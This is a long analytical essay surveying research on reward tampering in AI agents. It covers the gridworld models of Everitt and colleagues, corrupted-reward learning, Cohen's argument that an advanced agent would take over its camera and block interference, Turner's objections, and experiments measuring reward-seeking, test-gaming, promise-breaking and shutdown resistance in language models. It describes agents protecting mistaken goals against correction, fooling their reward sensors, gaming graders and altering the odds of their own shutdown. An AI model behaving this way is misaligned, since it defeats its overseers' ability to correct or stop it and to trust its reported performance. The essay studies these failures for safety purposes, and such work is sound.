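In *Core Safety Values for Provably Corrigible Agents*, Nayebi's single-reward robot rewires itself because it counts whatever reward it will receive afterwards. A robot that judged the future by its current reward function would gain nothing by rewiring itself. Both robots maximise reward in some sense, so knowing that an agent maximises reward isn't enough to tell whether it will tamper.

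Reward tampering means raising measured reward by changing how reward is produced instead of doing the intended task. It differs from exploiting a badly written reward function. Everitt, Krakovna and colleagues (2017), in *Reinforcement Learning with a Corrupted Reward Channel*, describe an agent in a boat-racing game that circled in a lagoon, hitting the same targets and losing every race. The agent wasn't tampering, because the scoring worked as written. Using a bug to overwrite the score would have been tampering. *Does Self-Evaluation Enable Wireheading in Language Models?* (2025) argues that the two problems need different remedies. The boat agent needs a better reward function, while tampering calls for designs in which the agent can't control its reward signal.

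### Reading incentives from a diagram

Much of the formal work on tampering uses *causal influence diagrams*, which show an agent's decisions, its objective and what causes what. *Understanding Agent Incentives using Causal Influence Diagrams* (Everitt, Ortega and colleagues, 2019) gives the example of a system that recommends a daily calorie intake to improve a user's fitness. The right intake depends on how active the user is, but the system has only a step count from a fitness tracker. The diagram has one shape for the decision (the recommendation), another for the utility (fitness) and a third for everything else. Solid arrows run from causes to effects, so activity has arrows to both the step count and fitness, and the recommendation has an arrow to fitness. A dotted arrow from the step count to the recommendation shows that the system has the step count when it decides.

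An agent can gain by influencing something only if arrows lead from its decision to that thing and from there to its utility. No arrow leads from the recommendation to the user's activity, so this system has no incentive to change how active the user is. If today's recommendation could affect the user's activity tomorrow, the diagram would need an arrow between them, and the system could then have an incentive to change it.

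A path in the diagram shows only that an incentive is possible, because the influence may be worthless to the agent, depending on the numbers assigned to the arrows. If the diagram is correct, having no path rules the incentive out. The safety results in this area therefore depend on the arrows the modeller leaves out, and each omission assumes that one thing in the world does not directly affect another.

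If every path from a variable to the utility passes through the agent's later decisions, the agent's only reason to influence that variable is to make it more informative.

### Rocks, diamonds and the user

In their paper on reward tampering, which appeared in 2019 and in its published form in 2021, Everitt and colleagues use a small gridworld. A robot pushes rocks and diamonds into a goal area, and at each step it receives

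reward = (diamond setting × diamonds in the area) + (rock setting × rocks in the area)

The user wants diamonds and no rocks, so the diamond setting should be +1 and the rock setting −1. By mistake, the two start out reversed. If the robot walks over the user's tile, the user corrects both settings. Each setting is also stored on its own tile, and the robot flips it between −1 and +1 by standing on that tile.

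Suppose there are one diamond and two rocks, and the goal area has room for all three. The table shows the best plan for each of three kinds of robot.

| How the robot judges a plan | What it does | Reward it receives per step | Value to the user per step |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| By the settings in force at each future step | Makes both settings +1 and delivers everything | 3 | −1 |
| By its current settings, taking account of how later changes would affect its behaviour | Avoids the user and the tiles, and delivers the rocks | 2 | −2 |
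| By its current settings, ignoring later changes | Walks over the user, accepts the correction and delivers the diamond | 1 | 1 |

The first row describes the standard reinforcement learning agent, which maximises the total reward it will observe. In the diagram, one path to the robot's future reward goes through the future settings, and the robot uses that path.

Jürgen Schmidhuber proposed the change that separates the first row from the other two, and Everitt and colleagues call it *current-reward-function optimisation*. In symbols, it replaces one subscript:

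- Standard agent: maximise the sum of R(S_t; Θ_t)
- Current-reward agent: maximise the sum of R(S_t; Θ_k)

S_t is the state at a future time t, Θ_t (theta) denotes the settings at that time, and Θ_k denotes the settings at the time of planning, k. When the current-reward robot considers flipping the diamond setting, it still counts a delivered diamond as −1, because that is the diamond's value under the robot's current settings. It therefore rates flipping the setting and then delivering the diamond no higher than delivering it at once.

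An earlier version of the paper has an example in which the incentive to tamper is easy to calculate. A robot can ask an expert, who tells the truth about what the user wants, or a fool, who always answers "rocks". It earns 1 each time it gathers what the latest answer named. It always succeeds with rocks but finds a diamond only one time in four. The expert has said "diamonds", and the robot has two actions left. Looking for diamonds twice earns 0.5 on average. Asking the fool and then picking up a rock earns 1, so the standard agent asks the fool. A current-reward agent keeps looking for diamonds, because the answer it has now is "diamonds" and it therefore gives the rock a value of 0.

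With *n* actions left, the standard agent asks the fool if its chance of finding a diamond is below 1 − 1/*n*. This threshold is 50% with two actions left and 99% with a hundred. When many actions remain, tampering is therefore worthwhile for the standard agent unless it would be almost perfect at its task without tampering.

### Protecting the reward function or ignoring changes to it

The second and third robots judge outcomes by the same settings and differ only in how they predict their own behaviour. The second predicts that if the user corrects it, it will start delivering diamonds, which it now regards as bad, so it keeps away from the user. Steve Omohundro argued in 2008 that agents in general would protect their goals for this reason. The third robot plans as if it would keep following its present settings even if they were changed. That prediction is false, but it removes any reason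 to prevent a correction.

*The Veto Variable* summarises a 2016 result by Everitt and others as showing that self-modification is harmless exactly when an agent judges futures by its current utility function. In the gridworld, "harmless" can only mean harmless to the goal the robot already has. The second robot judges futures this way, but it is the worst of the three for the user because it protects a mistaken goal.

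Ignoring changes also has a drawback, because the third robot has no more reason to seek a correction than to avoid one. It meets the user because it starts with a wall on one side and the user directly below, so the short way to the rocks crosses the user's tile. If the user stood in a far corner, the robot would deliver rocks indefinitely. Everitt and colleagues conclude that the choice depends on whether it matters more to protect the reward function from accidents or to let the user change it.

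An engineer might make this choice without noticing. Everitt and colleagues suggest that some variants of Sarsa naturally take account of later changes, while Q-learning ignores them. The two algorithms differed in the same way in their response to interruptions, and Langlois and Everitt found a similar split among common learning algorithms.

Both designs also need some arrows to be absent:

- The reward function must be *private*, meaning that it affects the world only through the agent's actions. If others can inspect it, the agent may want to change it to convince them that it will cooperate.
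- It must pay for states of the world and not for what the reward function itself will be later.
- For an agent that takes account of changes, the reward function must also carry no information about how the world works. Otherwise the agent might alter it just to learn something from the user's reaction.

Everitt and colleagues admit that these conditions will often be only partly met. They also say the conditions would be easy to miss without a causal diagram.

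Another repair, used in assistance games, lets an agent plan for corrections without resisting them by having it treat the user's real wishes as unknown and the user's corrections as evidence about them. A robot built this way walks straight to the user to find out what to gather. But it can dismiss a sound correction if its model of the user is wrong, which was the problem with Carey's faulty robot. The designer has to write much of that model by hand, since the robot never observes the true reward and can't learn from data how corrections relate to it.

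Alternatively, the robot can pursue the reward function that the user would have installed if the robot had followed some fixed, harmless policy, such as walking to the user and staying there. Nothing the robot actually does can change which reward function that is. However, it might ignore a real correction that the user wouldn't have made if it had followed that policy. Both kinds of robot still have an incentive to learn more about what the user wants, and Everitt and colleagues warn that this might lead an agent to interrogate people forcefully.

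### Fooling an honest reward function

An agent can leave its reward function alone and still feed it false information. Everitt and colleagues imagine a self-driving car that finds a bug in its GPS receiver, makes itself appear to have arrived, and stops driving.

In the second gridworld, the robot sees four tiles at a time and earns reward for each diamond in its latest view of the goal area. It can stick a picture of a diamond over part of its camera lens by standing on a certain tile. The robot earns more by collecting four pictures and walking to the goal area than it could from the one real diamond. Judging plans by the current reward function doesn't prevent this, because that function hasn't changed and counts each picture as a diamond.

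The robot has less incentive to tamper if it shares a camera with the reward function, because pictures placed in front of the camera to fool the reward function also stop the robot from seeing where it is going. Giving the reward function its own camera removes this drawback and makes tampering more attractive, even though it might look like a precaution.

One fix is to base the reward on everything the robot has done and seen. In the gridworld, the robot could receive reward only if it takes one step up, walks right and then stops. Such a reward function exists for any task that some fixed policy can reliably perform, but a designer who can write that function can usually write the policy directly.

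Bill Hibbard's more practical proposal is to compute the reward from the agent's *belief* about the world instead of its camera image. A robot that has just covered its lens with pictures of diamonds knows how they got there, so it doesn't believe there are four diamonds. The verdict changes because covering the lens no longer earns a reward.

This works only if the reward function matches the way the agent stores its beliefs. Suppose the agent is 90% sure that the diamond is on the left. One version of its internal model may store this as (0.9, 0.1) and a retrained version as (0.1, 0.9). A reward function made for the first version would then encourage the opposite behaviour in the second. An agent that foresees this has a reason to resist retraining, while one that ignores later changes doesn't, so designers again face the choice between the second and third robots. The agent's observations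 must also reveal the truth at least sometimes, because a belief can't contain information that the agent never received.

### Can an agent learn which rewards to trust?

The 2017 paper examines whether an agent can do well when its reward has been falsified, regardless of who or what falsified it. In its model, a *corrupt reward MDP*, every state has a true reward and an observed reward, which may differ. In one example, a house robot discovers that standing in the shower short-circuits its sensor and gives the maximum reading.

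Without some limit on how rewards can be corrupted, no agent can guarantee good performance. Suppose a robot observes a reward of 1 in the shower and 0 when it bakes a cake. Both rewards may be correct or both may be reversed, and the robot can't find out which from its observations. If it spends a share *x* of its time in the shower, its true reward per step averages *x* in the first case and 1 − *x* in the second. An agent that knew the true rewards would earn 1 per step in either case, so the robot loses at least half of that in one of them. The general theorem is proved in the same way. Every possible world has a counterpart with the same observations and opposite true rewards, so no agent's worst-case loss can be less than half of the greatest possible one.

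Everitt and colleagues prove that corrupted reward readings can cause large losses even when they are rare. Suppose an agent can move freely between 100 states with true rewards of 0.01, 0.02 and so on up to 1, and the readings for the best and worst states are swapped. An agent that maximises observed reward settles in the worst state and gets 0.99 less true reward at every step than it would in the best state, although 98 of the 100 readings are correct. An agent that treats the readings only as evidence about true reward can do just as badly, because it cannot tell which two are wrong.

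This is a worst case, and an agent that correctly believes such swaps are rare will lose little on average. But it shows that errors can be large even when there are few of them. Everitt and colleagues considered assuming that every observed reward is close to the true one, but rejected this because all their motivating examples violate it. In the shower example, the observed reward is at its maximum while the true reward is small.

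The difficulty arises because each state reports only on its own value, so nothing contradicts a state that overstates it. The conclusion reverses if states can also report on one another. The paper's smallest example has two states, each worth 0 or 1, and at most one of them is corrupt, meaning that it gives false reports. An ordinary agent sees 0 in the first state and 1 in the second. The true values may be 0 and 1, but they may also be 0 and 0, or 1 and 1. If the agent can check both values from each state and gets 0 and 1 both times, those values must be correct, because otherwise both states would be corrupt.

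If at most *q* states are corrupt, the agent can learn every true reward as long as it can observe each one either from a state known to be safe or from more than 2*q* states. With ten corrupt states and no state known to be safe, it needs 21 reports, so that the 11 accurate reports outnumber the false ones. With only 20, the ten false reports could agree and produce a tie. When this condition holds, the agent's average loss per step shrinks to zero.

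Such reports can come from stories or from occasional careful human evaluations. For example, a robot in the living room can hear a story about why standing in the shower all day is not good housekeeping. Everitt and colleagues consider both sources safer than an assistance game, where the human's actions mainly give the robot information about states it could reach from its current one.

The theorem assumes that corruption depends on where the agent is when it receives a report. This fits a short-circuited sensor, but a supervisor who is wrong about showers is wrong wherever the agent is, so 21 reports that all repeat her opinion are no more informative than one. The theorem also assumes that the agent can get from any state to any other, so it doesn't cover states the agent can't leave, such as one that results from successful and permanent tampering.

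When such reports aren't available, the paper suggests having the agent pick at random among the states that look good, a method called *quantilisation*. If 100 states look good and one of them is corrupt, this agent picks the corrupt one 1% of the time, while an agent that always picks the highest reading may pick it every time. Quantilisation helps when good states greatly outnumber corrupt ones.

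### A box, a camera and six assumptions

In *Advanced Artificial Agents Intervene in the Provision of Reward*, Cohen, Hutter and Osborne (2022) argue that a sufficiently advanced agent will seek out the corrupt state. They assume the designers have a magic box that displays how good the world is as a number between 0 and 1. A camera reads the number, and a program passes it to the agent as reward. The agent has to learn how the world works.

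The agent's past rewards fit two hypotheses equally well, that reward is the number on the box or that it is the number the camera sees. The agent can test this by holding a card with a different number in front of the camera. The reward matches the number on the card, so the agent rejects the first hypothesis. Its best plan is then to control what the camera sees and stop anyone from interfering.

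Designers could try to prevent this by showing the camera some cards during training and pressing a button that marks those rewards as invalid. Cohen replies in Hear This Idea's podcast interview *Michael Cohen on Input Tampering in Advanced RL Agents* that the second hypothesis then becomes "the number the camera sees while nobody presses the button", which is slightly more complicated but still fits all the evidence. He leaves open whether designers could make this hypothesis so complicated that the agent would disregard it.

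The argument needs six assumptions. Cohen's essay *AI X-risk >35% mostly based on a recent peer-reviewed argument* restates them and gives most of the exceptions below.

| What the argument assumes | Where it may fail |
| --- | --- |
| 1. The agent forms hypotheses about its unknown environment, including the source of its reward, at least as well as a person | A trained policy that never considers where reward comes from |
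| 2. It weighs the costs and benefits of learning rationally | A pessimistic agent that Cohen designed, and perhaps quantilising agents |
| 3. It has no strong initial bias against the camera hypothesis | A chess program, for which "I get reward for winning" is far simpler than a theory about computers on Earth |
| 4. Testing the two hypotheses is cheap | An agent with a short horizon, or one that has stopped learning |
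| 5. If no theoretical argument rules out a feat, an agent with enough possible actions can probably manage it | An agent sealed in a box with its operator until the task ends |
| 6. An advanced agent can beat a weaker one if winning is possible | Agents that aren't far enough ahead of people |

Assumptions 2 to 4 interact, as a small calculation shows. Suppose honest work earns the agent 0.6 per step and control of the camera would earn 1. The agent gives the camera hypothesis a 1% chance, and testing it takes up one step of work. The test then has an expected gain of 0.004 for each remaining step, so it takes 150 steps to make up for the lost 0.6. An agent that plans only 100 steps ahead won't run the test. Nor will an agent that plans a million steps ahead but gives the hypothesis a one-in-a-million chance, because it would need 1.5 million steps. Each assumption can therefore be slightly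 wrong without changing the conclusion, but how wrong it can be depends on the others.

*MONA* (2025) uses a causal influence diagram to reach a similar conclusion about horizons. An ordinary reinforcement learner has an incentive to control every later state and reward, but an agent that optimises one step at a time, with an overseer's approval in place of future rewards, has an incentive to control only the current state and reward.

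The agent's planning horizon also explains why the authors expect it to do more than put a card in front of a lens. *The danger of advanced artificial intelligence controlling its own feedback*, published in The Conversation, argues that deploying a sufficiently advanced reinforcement learner would probably be incompatible with humanity's survival. One of the podcast's hosts objected that an agent could hack its own code much more easily than it could take over the world. Cohen answered that if an agent only hacked itself, it would expect people to shut it down the next day. He added that it would go to great lengths to cut its risk of losing control from one in a million to one in ten million. If the agent earns full reward every day for a million years, that improvement is worth about 330 days of reward. If it plans only one year ahead, the same improvement is worth about 28 seconds of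 reward, and almost any penalty for the effort would deter it. In *Satisfied, Not Solving* (2026), an experiment with small trained agents, capping the total reward didn't stop them from tampering, but a modest penalty for tampering did.

Cohen's essay also criticises the remedies of Everitt and colleagues. He argues that if designers give an agent its reward function, an agent that plans with a model of the world does not need to model that function as something it could change, so the problem in the first gridworld does not arise. The agent would tamper with the inputs instead. He considers the belief-based fix unworkable because it would require designers to supply a perfect model of the world by hand.

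The paper's requirement is slightly weaker, since the agent can learn its model as long as the reward function can read the result. But someone still has to establish which internal states mean "there is a diamond in the goal area", and the paper shows only that this is possible in principle. The two analyses reach different conclusions because Everitt and colleagues give the agent a reward function that it can apply to imagined futures, while Cohen's agent receives only a signal and has to guess what it represents.

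### Is reward a goal or a training signal?

All these models define the agent as a maximiser of some reward. Turner, who proved the power-seeking theorems, disputes this for trained policies. Turner argues that reward is the signal that shapes a policy during training, not the target the policy optimises, and that the policy may end up pursuing something else.

His example is a robot whose trainer presses a button each time it puts trash in a can. Each press strengthens whatever led up to it, such as recognising trash and grasping it. It doesn't strengthen thoughts about the button, because they played no part. If the robot later learns what the button does, it can foresee that pressing the button itself would reinforce button-pressing and make it less interested in trash. A robot that cares about trash therefore has a reason to leave the button alone. The second robot in the gridworld reasons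 the same way to protect its current goal, but here the goal came from training and isn't the reward function.

Turner argues that training need not favour reward-seekers, even though it selects for high reward, because it selects just as strongly for everything that goes along with reward. If the robot gets reward only for reaching a goal and the goal is the only red object, training also selects for reaching red objects. Similarly, evolution selected for reproductive success without producing animals that mainly pursue reproductive success as such.

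Some theorems seem to support the opposite conclusion. The 2017 paper notes that Q-learning with a simple table of values converges to the policy that maximises observed reward, including corrupt reward. Turner answers that such guarantees require the agent to keep trying every action, and that a real robot that did so would soon destroy itself. The conclusion can therefore be reversed by changing how often the robot explores. If it trains for 10,000 episodes with a one-in-a-million chance of hitting the button in each, the chance that it ever does so is about 1%. If the chance per episode is one in a thousand, it will almost certainly hit the button several times, and each time the reward will make it more likely to do so again. Turner accepts this and advises keeping the button away from the robot until it can understand the consequences.

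An agent that plans can predict what pressing the button would do without ever having pressed it. Turner agrees that *AIXI*, a theoretical agent that considers every computable environment and chooses the actions with the highest expected reward, would seize the button. He limits his argument mainly to *policy-gradient* methods, which adjust a policy directly after each reward, without such planning. *Superintelligent Agents Pose Catastrophic Risks* (2025) calls tampering a "uniquely rational solution" for an agent that takes reward maximisation seriously, and adds that even the possibility of tampering later would give the agent reasons to preserve itself and deceive people. That may well be right about such an agent, but it assumes the premise that Turner denies. The remaining disagreement is about which kind of agent training will produce. According to the forum question *when is reward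 ever the optimization target*, the writer Gwern holds that reward is the target for a broad range of learning algorithms.

Cohen's first assumption is the one most at risk from arguments like Turner's, and Cohen has a more specific reply to them. He considers an agent that plays a long series of unfamiliar video games, 50 times each. To do well, it has to work out in the first few rounds what earns reward and then pursue it. Cohen concludes that any agent that is good at many tasks must be able to seek reward deliberately, and that once it found this strategy effective, it would use it elsewhere.

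This is a good argument that a capable agent will use reward as *evidence* of what counts as success, but it doesn't establish what the agent will do when reward and success differ. Turner calls something a reward optimiser only if it reliably prefers reward without the task to the task without reward, and an agent could play all those games well without that preference. Whether the agent has the preference depends on which of the two hypotheses about reward it finds more natural, so Turner's argument bears on Cohen's third assumption as much as on the first.

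Turner also points out that most people don't arrange their lives around stimulating their brain's reward system, although he thinks their values come largely from reinforcement learning. Cohen replies that people have many innate drives, such as sexual attraction, that they didn't learn from reward, so their restraint is weak evidence about a machine that learns only from reward.

Turner has since withdrawn one of his premises. In 2022 he assumed that a system would have no thoughts about reward early in training, so training could not strengthen any. But language models are trained on text about reward, and about AI systems that pursue it, before reinforcement learning begins. He now considers reward-seeking more likely, though he still predicts that ordinary training won't produce it spontaneously.

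## Which versions of these models fit the systems that exist?

Experiments on trained models can partly settle Turner and Cohen's disagreement about what training produces. Measurements also bear on three other assumptions that determine the conclusions of formal safety results: how often people's answers mislead a machine, whether a machine has one consistent set of preferences, and whether it must have preferences about how long it runs.

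### How often do people's approvals mislead?

In the off-switch game, a robot that is 60% confident in its plan keeps asking as long as no more than about 31% of the answers are wrong. At 90% confidence the limit is about 1.2%. These thresholds can't be compared directly with how often annotators disagree when they rate the output of language models, because people can disagree without either making an error. Wu (2026), in *Aligning to Illusions*, reports that researchers and annotators agreed on only 63% of the comparisons in a widely used dataset. Two people would agree about that often if they shared one view and each misreported it a quarter of the time, or if they never made a mistake but wanted different things in 37% of cases. *Hidden Consensus* (2026) cites research that traces disagreement to ambiguous questions and differing values as well as to noise. *How Humans Help LLMs* (2025)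 puts "preference noise" above 20% in many datasets, but that figure may also include disagreement that isn't error.

Annotators who contradict themselves are better evidence. Ghafouri, Choi and colleagues (2026), in *RLHF May Not Reflect Genuine Preferences*, looked for cases where one annotator had rated two nearly identical items on a 100-point scale. The two scores differed by at least 15 points in 19.9% of such pairs in one dataset and 35.7% in another. One annotator rated the same exchange of greetings three times, giving it 10, 50 and 100. But a 15-point gap does not necessarily turn approval into disapproval, and often the annotator may have had no preference to misreport. Of 44 cases where the two items were identical but the scores diverged, the researchers attributed 25 to annotators who had no real opinion.

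To measure error itself, researchers need to know the right answer. Wen, Zhong and colleagues (2024), in *Language Models Learn to Mislead Humans via RLHF*, gave programmers ten minutes to judge whether a program written by a language model was correct. The programmers judged 31.3% of the programs wrongly, which is almost exactly the limit for the 60% confident robot. The researchers then trained the model with reinforcement learning from human feedback (RLHF), the standard method of rewarding a model for output that people are predicted to approve. The programs got hardly any better, but the programmers' error rate rose to 45.7%. The off-switch theorems treat the error rate as a property of the human, but here it also depended on how the model was trained. These models were small by today's standards, so the figures are weak evidence about current systems.

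A single error rate also doesn't show which way people err. In *EduPanel* (2026), experts checked an AI's ratings of teaching videos. They caught 44% of the errors the researchers had planted and objected to 10% of the correct ratings. Suppose Alice had the same error rates when judging hotels, and Rob's prior were spread evenly over a range of 100 points, as in the earlier examples. Rob would ask her if it were between about 44% and 68% confident that she would like the hotel. It would book without asking if it were more confident than that, and drop the idea if it were less confident.

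The closest match to the game's human is someone who clicks "allow" or "deny" when a software agent asks for permission. *Do User-Authored Permission Policies Improve Protection Against AI Agent Overreach?* (2026) showed people requests for actions beyond the agent's task. Under the three permission systems it compared, they approved 40%, 46% and 67% of these requests. The 67% figure comes from people who had written their own permission rules, but it covers only the actions those rules referred back to them, so it doesn't show that writing rules makes people careless. Also, some participants may not have minded the extra access.

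In the off-switch game, careless approval doesn't deter a confident robot from asking. If Alice approved 40% of the bad hotels, the 90% confident Rob would still ask her, provided she refused fewer than about 0.7% of the good ones. The theorem's conclusion that Rob defers to her would then hold.

A designer also can't infer the error rate from people's confidence. In *Looks Fine to Me* (2026), 36 people overseeing coding agents were about equally confident on every task, although the share of defects they caught varied widely. Software practitioners' accounts in *Let the Agent Do It?* (2026) suggest that repeated approval may reflect fatigue rather than preference. Asking people to confirm a choice may not help much either. Wu had 50 people pick the better of two AI responses and then, on some trials, presented the rejected response as the one they had picked. They didn't notice the swap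 in 91% of 200 such trials, and many justified a choice they hadn't made.

The version of the game with a faultless human doesn't describe the people in any of these studies. Their measured error rates are low enough that a very uncertain robot would keep asking the human, but far too high for a confident robot to do so. The studies don't measure how often people would err with a more capable machine, whose proposals may be harder to check. Most of the studies also concern text or code, and people may be more careful with a real off switch.

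### Do language models have one utility function?

Most of the theorems assume an agent whose choices fit a single utility function. *Utility Engineering* (2025) argues that language models come close to this. It tests the claim by offering a model many pairs of outcomes, fitting a number to each outcome, and checking how well the numbers predict the model's choices. According to the summary in *How AI Systems Think About Education* (2026), the fit improves as models get larger.

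Newer models give similar results on this test. *When Preferences Fail to Become Incentives* (2026) fitted utilities for seven models in four areas, including countries and policies, and then used them to predict choices left out of the fitting. The predictions were right 94.4% of the time on average, and at least 88.9% of the time for each of the 28 combinations of model and area.

In *Multiple latent orderings better predict language model preferences*, Chawla, Thompson and Young (2026) studied seven models and four tasks. They often found choices that run in a circle, with A preferred to B, B to C, and C to A. Earlier work had treated such circles as random noise around one true ranking, but they found that a mixture of several rankings often explained them better.

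A mixture of consistent rankings can produce circular preferences. Suppose a model ranks three hotels by comfort, price or location, and is equally likely to use each consideration when someone asks. The rankings are A-B-C, B-C-A and C-A-B, respectively. The model then picks A over B, B over C, and C over A, each two times in three. No single set of numbers assigned to the hotels can reproduce this pattern.

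The two findings conflict less than they seem to, because a single ranking can predict 94% of choices while the other 6% leaves room for cycles, and the studies used different tasks. But they have different consequences for the theorems. If the remaining choices are noise, expected utility is a reasonable approximation. If they come from several rankings, a theorem about one utility function may hold for each ranking separately but fail for the model as a whole.

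Neither result settles whether models have *complete* preferences, which Thornley's theorems assume. When a model splits its choices evenly between two outcomes, the fitting procedure gives them nearly equal numbers, as if the model valued them about equally. But the model might not rank them at all. To distinguish these cases, researchers could improve one outcome slightly and see whether the model still splits its choices. Accuracy on held-out pairs doesn't test this.

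A system can also say which outcomes it prefers without working to bring them about. *When Preferences Fail to Become Incentives* reports that systems' behaviour does not match the utilities fitted to their answers. This mismatch matters more for the theorems than a few points of predictive accuracy, because an agent that avoids shutdown to get what it wants has to act on its preferences. If the fit does keep improving as systems get larger, the single-utility models may describe future systems better than present ones, but the trend would still be about stated choices.

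### Do trained models pursue reward?

A model that pursues what its developers intend and a model that pursues a high score behave identically whenever the score rewards the intended behaviour. To tell them apart, Højmark, Scheurer and colleagues (*Measuring Reward-Seeking via Contrastive Belief Updates*, 2026) changed what models believed about the *grader*, the automated process that scores their output. They trained two copies of a model on thousands of invented documents. For one copy, the documents described a grader that rewards finishing the task by any means and company leaders who want honesty. For the other, they described a grader that rewards honesty and leaders who want the task finished by any means. The documents never showed an AI acting on this information, so the copies had no examples of such behaviour to imitate.

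The researchers applied this to versions of OpenAI's o3 saved at different points in a reinforcement learning run for capabilities, with no safety training. In one test, the model has to promise a supervisor not to use a certain file-editing tool, but can then finish its task only by using it. The table shows how often the model broke its promise.

| Version of o3 | Believes the grader rewards finishing the task | Believes the grader rewards honesty |
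| --- | --- | --- |
| Early in training | 40% | 24% |
| Late in training | 87% | 9% |

The late version broke its promise about as often before seeing any documents as it did in the 87% condition. Learning that the grader wanted honesty changed its behaviour, but learning that the company's leaders wanted it made little difference.

A second set of tests used purely stylistic choices, such as single or double quotation marks, and set the grader's influence against that of users, company leaders and a fictional European law. The grader's influence grew over the training run, while the balance among the other three changed comparatively little. This makes it less likely that the later versions had simply become better at absorbing documents. The method also gave the expected result on two models that Redwood Research, an AI safety organisation, had separately trained to cheat on coding tests.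 The average shift towards the grader's preferred style rose from 33 to 86 percentage points in one model, but only from 2 to 15 in the other.

These results count against Turner's prediction that ordinary training won't produce reward-seeking by itself, and they support Cohen's first assumption, that an advanced agent forms hypotheses about where its reward comes from. In tests designed to bring out reward-seeking, the o3 versions reasoned explicitly about graders in about 30% of transcripts. But the evidence about growth over training comes from a single run of one family of models, on mostly short programming tasks. Højmark and colleagues also had to adjust their documents repeatedly before the method worked reliably. Their definition of reward-seeking covers both a model that values reward for its own sake and one that seeks approval to protect some other goal, and the two could behave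 very differently when nobody is grading them.

Following the grader in these tests does not count as tampering, because the models had no opportunity to alter it. Models more often exploit a flawed test than tamper with a grader. *EvalSafetyGap* (2026) cites a benchmark on which DeepSeek-V3 exploited loopholes in 0.6% of cases and R1-Zero, a version of it tuned with reinforcement learning, in 13.9%, but warns that these rates come from one task design and one model family. Højmark and colleagues also cite a June 2026 evaluation by METR, an independent evaluator, in which OpenAI's GPT-5.6 Sol used its intermediate submissions to extract information about hidden tests. METR recorded a higher cheating rate for GPT-5.6 Sol than for any other public model it had evaluated in the same set-up.

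The main experiment on tampering in the strict sense is by Denison and colleagues (2024), who trained language models on a series of tasks that were increasingly easy to game. Some models then rewrote their own reward function in a new setting without being trained to. *Assessing the Empirical Evidence for Loss of Control from Agentic General-Purpose AI* (2026) reports that this happened less than 1% of the time, but that neither retraining against gaming nor training for harmlessness eliminated it. Based on this experiment and a study of reasoning models that gamed their tasks, the review rates the case for this kind of behaviour "weakly plausible", partly because the training was so artificial.

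The experiment therefore shows that a trained model can generalise from gaming to tampering, but not how often ordinary training would cause this. It also provides little evidence about Cohen's larger claim, which concerns agents that plan far ahead, because none of these experiments gave a model a long period of future reward to protect.

### Can training remove the preference for running longer?

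Several studies have found leading models resisting shutdown in artificial settings, but Thorstad considers this evidence too limited to support conclusions about catastrophic cases. Thornley's remedy is an agent with no preference between runs of different lengths, which has so far been tried only in small experiments.

The training method makes an agent repeat the same task many times and reduces its reward for choosing the same length of run too often. Suppose the agent can choose a short or a long run, and has chosen long in its first two attempts. With the setting used for the simplest agents, a third long run earns 90% of the normal reward and a short one about 111%. The agent can't remember its earlier attempts, so it can't alternate. Its best policy is to choose each length half the time and then do as well as it can within that length. Thornley et al. (2025), in *Towards Shutdownable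 Agents via Stochastic Choice*, first got this to work with simple agents collecting coins in a small grid.

Cullen and colleagues then tested neural-network agents on grids they hadn't seen in training. An ordinary agent almost always picked the same length in a given grid. The specially trained agents mixed the lengths, though not quite evenly, and collected about 74% of the coins available in the time they had chosen, compared with 64% to 67% for ordinary agents. The researchers hadn't expected an improvement, and suggest that acting partly at random kept the agents from memorising the training grids.

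They then trained two small language models, Qwen3-8B and Llama-3.1-8B-Instruct, on multiple-choice questions about tasks such as writing a policy memo. Qwen chose the longer run 99.5% of the time before training and 49% of the time afterwards. After training, it still picked the better result among runs of the same length.

The harder test was whether this would carry over to a choice the models hadn't trained on, between leaving the odds of an early shutdown alone and paying to change them. In one example, a model is drafting a speech:

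| | Score if shut down early | Score if shut down late | Expected score |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Leave the odds alone | 4 (60% likely) | 9 (40% likely) | 6.0 |
| Change the odds | 3 (30% likely) | 8 (70% likely) | 6.5 |

As in Thornley's paperclip example, a model that maximises its expected score changes the odds, and one that satisfies his condition leaves them alone. Over 500 such questions, training had these effects:

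| | Average probability of changing the odds | Share of questions where that was the likeliest answer |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Qwen | 62%, falling to 30% | 59%, falling to 1% |
| Llama | 42%, falling to 23% | 53%, falling to 0% |

This result is better if the model always gives its likeliest answer, because it then almost never interferes with its shutdown. If it draws answers at random according to their probabilities, as language models often do, Qwen still interferes three times in ten. Over ten independent choices of that kind, it would interfere at least once about 97% of the time. Thornley's theorem is about agents that *never* give anything up to change the odds, so these models have moved towards its conclusion but do not satisfy it.

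Further tests checked whether the models had learned the intended rule or just a habit of leaving shutdown alone. Qwen followed the rule, tending to change the odds when doing so improved the score in both columns. Llama tended to avoid changing them even then, so its low figures in the table are weaker evidence for the theory. In an earlier experiment, a smaller Llama model could run longer by influencing a human overseer, and training cut the rate at which it did so from 91% to 47%.

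Together these experiments show that models need not have complete preferences, at least when they are small and answer questions in a fixed format. Developers can train a model to choose at random between run lengths, and some of the behaviour the theory predicts then follows without direct training. However, the models had no real ability to resist shutdown, and their answers had no consequences. Thornley intends the method as a failsafe for capable agents whose other goals have gone wrong, so it would be of little use if random choice were as hard to instil as good goals. Thornley expects it to be easier, because developers can see exactly how long an agent chose to run and can therefore reward that choice accurately. Cullen and colleagues leave the comparison to future work.

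## How much should this sensitivity lower our confidence?

A safety theorem gives the chance that a machine fails if the theorem's assumptions hold. Someone deciding whether to deploy the machine needs the chance that it fails, with no "if". Ord, Hillerbrand and Sandberg (2008), in *Probing the Improbable*, connect the two with a formula. They wrote it for catastrophic risks such as accidents at particle colliders, but it applies to any argument that ends in a probability:

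P(X) = P(X | A) × P(A) + P(X | not A) × P(not A)

X is the failure, and A means that the argument is sound. The first term is the failure rate if the argument is sound, multiplied by the chance that it is sound, and the second is the same product for the case where the argument is unsound.

An argument can be sound in this sense even if some of its assumptions are slightly false. Ord and colleagues divide an argument into its background theory, its model and its calculations. The calculations have to be correct, but the theory and the model only have to be *adequate*, which means accurate enough to predict the features that matter. Newtonian mechanics is adequate for many purposes, though not for electron orbits.

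### From one in a million to one in a hundred

Suppose a proof puts the chance that a machine resists shutdown at one in a million. Suppose also that there is a 5% chance that the proof's assumptions are materially wrong, and that in that case the machine resists 20% of the time. The overall chance of resistance is then 0.95 × 0.000001 + 0.05 × 0.2, or about 1%. Nearly all of this comes from the second term, so proving an even smaller chance under the same assumptions would barely change the total.

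| Change to the example | Chance that the machine resists |
| --- | --- |
| None | 1.0001% |
| The proof's figure falls to one in a billion | 1.0000% |
| Doubt about the assumptions falls from 5% to 1% | 0.2001% |
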